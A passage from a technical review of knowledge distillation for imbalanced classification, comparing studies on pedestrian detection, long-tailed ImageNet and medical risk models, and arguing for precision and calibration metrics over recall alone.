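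Kim and colleagues suggest that the shift towards "no pedestrian" may come from the teacher, which gave the correct class an average probability of about 0.75 when a pedestrian was present and 0.85 when none was. The shift may also come from the class weights. The hard loss favoured pedestrians by 3.28 to 1, but the soft loss had no class weights, so adding it weakened the correction. If the student could learn only a single probability of "pedestrian" for all examples, the weighted labels alone would set it at 0.77. Adding the soft loss with equal weight at temperature 1 would lower it to 0.67, or to 0.68 with a perfect teacher. The soft loss's lack of class weights can't be the whole explanation, because two methods that add no soft targets also lowered recall by more than two points.

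### A gate that made the shift larger

Kim and colleagues' own method is an on-off version of adaptive weighting. When a second of data contains a pedestrian and the teacher gives "no pedestrian" a probability above 0.4, the method drops the soft loss and uses only the hard label. Otherwise it uses both. Recall fell by a further 1.7 points compared with ordinary distillation, although the method might be expected to protect the rare class.

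One likely reason is that more of the remaining soft loss comes from the common class. The method also divides the soft loss by the number of examples it keeps, so each counts for more. Suppose a batch has 32 seconds with pedestrians and 32 without, and the gate drops eight of those with pedestrians. The remaining 56 each count $64/56 = 1.14$ times as much as before, and 57 per cent of them contain no pedestrian. The gate can also remove useful targets. If the teacher gives a pedestrian a score of 0.55 and the student gives 0.40, the soft loss would have raised the student's score, but the gate discards the teacher's target.

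The rescaling makes the test hard to interpret, because the gated student differs from the ordinary one both in which examples have soft targets and in how much those targets count. Dropping the same number of examples at random would have helped separate the two effects, but Kim and colleagues didn't run this control. The gate's effects on balanced accuracy and F1 (which combines precision and recall) were also too small to distinguish from chance.

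The experiment covers one campus, two classes and a single training run for each configuration and test session. The teacher's balanced accuracy was 89.9 per cent, far above the student's, but some of what appeared in the teacher's images may have made no sound for the student to detect. An image student receives the same kind of input as its teacher, so it might improve much more at telling classes apart.

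### Other attempts to separate the two effects

In *LiteInception* (2026), a study of aircraft fault diagnosis, distillation shifted the student the other way, raising recall from 73.46 to 75.85 per cent and lowering precision by about 1.5 points. *LiteInception* presents distillation as a way to tune this trade-off that is different from moving a decision threshold. Testing that claim requires comparing the two students at the same recall or false-alarm rate.

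Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested rebalancing on a larger scale, though without distillation. They retrained risk models on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients, after evening out the classes by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or creating synthetic rare ones (SMOTE). None of the three methods consistently improved the models' ranking of patients, and all made the predicted risks less accurate. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 per cent of the participants had, duplicating rare cases left one model's ROC-AUC, another measure of ranking, at 0.83 but raised its Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting a 4 per cent risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.038.

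The evidence isn't unanimous. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared resampling methods on five datasets using ensembles of decision trees, and concluded that SMOTE's gains in discrimination usually justify a small loss of calibration. Discarding examples from common classes did much more damage, especially when classes were severely imbalanced.

### What would settle the question for long-tailed images?

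To show that a student recognises rare classes better, and doesn't only predict them more often, a study would need to report accuracy for every group of classes, precision on the tail classes and calibration. It would also need to include a baseline whose scores are rescaled after training to favour rare classes. Papers usually report only the accuracy for each group, as *Focal-SAM* (2025) does. Du and Wu criticise that convention and propose the harmonic mean of the recall on each class, which is low when any class is neglected but still doesn't account for false alarms.

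Better measures already exist. *Towards Heterogeneous Long-tailed Learning* (2023) includes average precision across classes, the multi-class counterpart of PR-AUC. *Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification* (2021) reports calibration error for each group and a threshold-free measure of how well a model detects tail images.

The most informative image study is Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Empirical Risk Minimization for Unbiased Long-tailed Classification*. Their student learns from the hard labels and from the soft targets of a model corrected for class imbalance. The weight on the hard label varies by image:

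$$w = \frac{L_o^{\gamma}}{L_o^{\gamma} + L_c^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L_o$ is an ordinary model's loss on the image, $L_c$ is the corrected model's loss, and the soft target gets the remaining weight, $1-w$. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.5 on ImageNet-LT. If the ordinary model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on a fox picture and the corrected model gives it 0.4, the label has a weight of 0.80. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 on a dog picture, the label's weight is only 0.14.

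The table shows their results on ImageNet-LT, in per cent. TDE, which served as the student's teacher here, is a more elaborate correction that is also applied after training.

| Model | Head recall | Tail recall | Tail precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6 | 15.0 | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| Scores adjusted for class size after training | 60.4 | 23.8 | 32.0 | 48.9 |
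| Classifier weights rescaled after training | 61.8 | 27.4 | 43.7 | 49.6 |
| TDE | 62.7 | 31.4 | 39.5 | 51.8 |
| Student taught by TDE | 68.6 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 54.1 |

Adjusting the scores for class size raised tail recall by 8.8 points but nearly halved tail precision, as expected when a model only predicts tail classes more often. The student is best compared with the rescaled classifier, because their tail recall is almost identical. The student's tail precision is 8.3 points higher and its head recall is 6.8 points higher, so it distinguishes between classes better.

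Zhu and colleagues also froze each network's features and retrained the last layer on the full, balanced ImageNet. Accuracy was 56.5 per cent with features from either ordinary training or TDE, and 58.9 per cent with the student's. On a CIFAR-100 test set as long-tailed as the training data, the student matched the 66.4 per cent of ordinary training, while the corrected models scored at most 60.8. The adaptive weights seem to contribute to these gains, since students trained with one fixed mixing weight did noticeably worse on CIFAR-100-LT.

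### Which gains are still ambiguous?

BiKD's gains are the hardest to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues don't report averages for each group of classes or a baseline rescaled after training. As the fox example shows, shifting the threshold alone can raise accuracy on a balanced test by many points.

Balanced Knowledge Distillation raised tail accuracy and lowered head accuracy, as would happen if the student only predicted rare classes more often. On ImageNet-LT, a method without a teacher did about as well, so better discrimination may account for little of the gain there. The evidence for better recognition is stronger for DiVE, which beat the rescaled classifier on head, medium and tail classes in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, although they don't report its precision.

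Seonghak Kim's Long-Tailed Knowledge Distillation gives some evidence of better recognition but doesn't settle the question. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, its ResNet8×4 student had higher accuracy than one trained with ordinary distillation, both on the tail classes and on the average of the other classes. Adding one constant to every tail score can't raise accuracy on the other classes. But those classes include both head and medium groups, so shifting predictions from head to medium classes could also raise their average. The method also beat logit adjustment without a teacher, which suggests that it does more than correct for class size. Precision on the tail classes would show how much of the tail gain comes from better recognition.

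Wang and colleagues compare methods by varying how much the training favours the worst class and plotting the resulting trade-off between worst-class and balanced accuracy. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, its advantage doesn't depend on how much each paper's training favours the worst class.

### When is a shift worth having?

Predicting a rare class more often can be valuable when missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, a model with well-calibrated probabilities should report the rare class whenever its probability exceeds $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. In the pedestrian study, ordinary distillation avoided 67 false alarms per 1,000 seconds but missed five more pedestrians than the baseline. At the default threshold, the baseline is therefore the better detector if a miss is worse than about 13 false alarms. *LiteInception* applies the same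 reasoning to aircraft, where an undetected fault is far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

The simplest way to make a model predict rare classes more often is usually to move the decision threshold after training. This leaves the probabilities intact and lets the user change the balance later, and Andersen and colleagues recommend it for clinical models. Researchers seldom check how retraining affects the probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found none that used a calibration measure to evaluate a method. With many classes, however, adjusting a model after training is harder, because the multipliers applied to its outputs can overfit the validation images, as happened to Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-100-LT.
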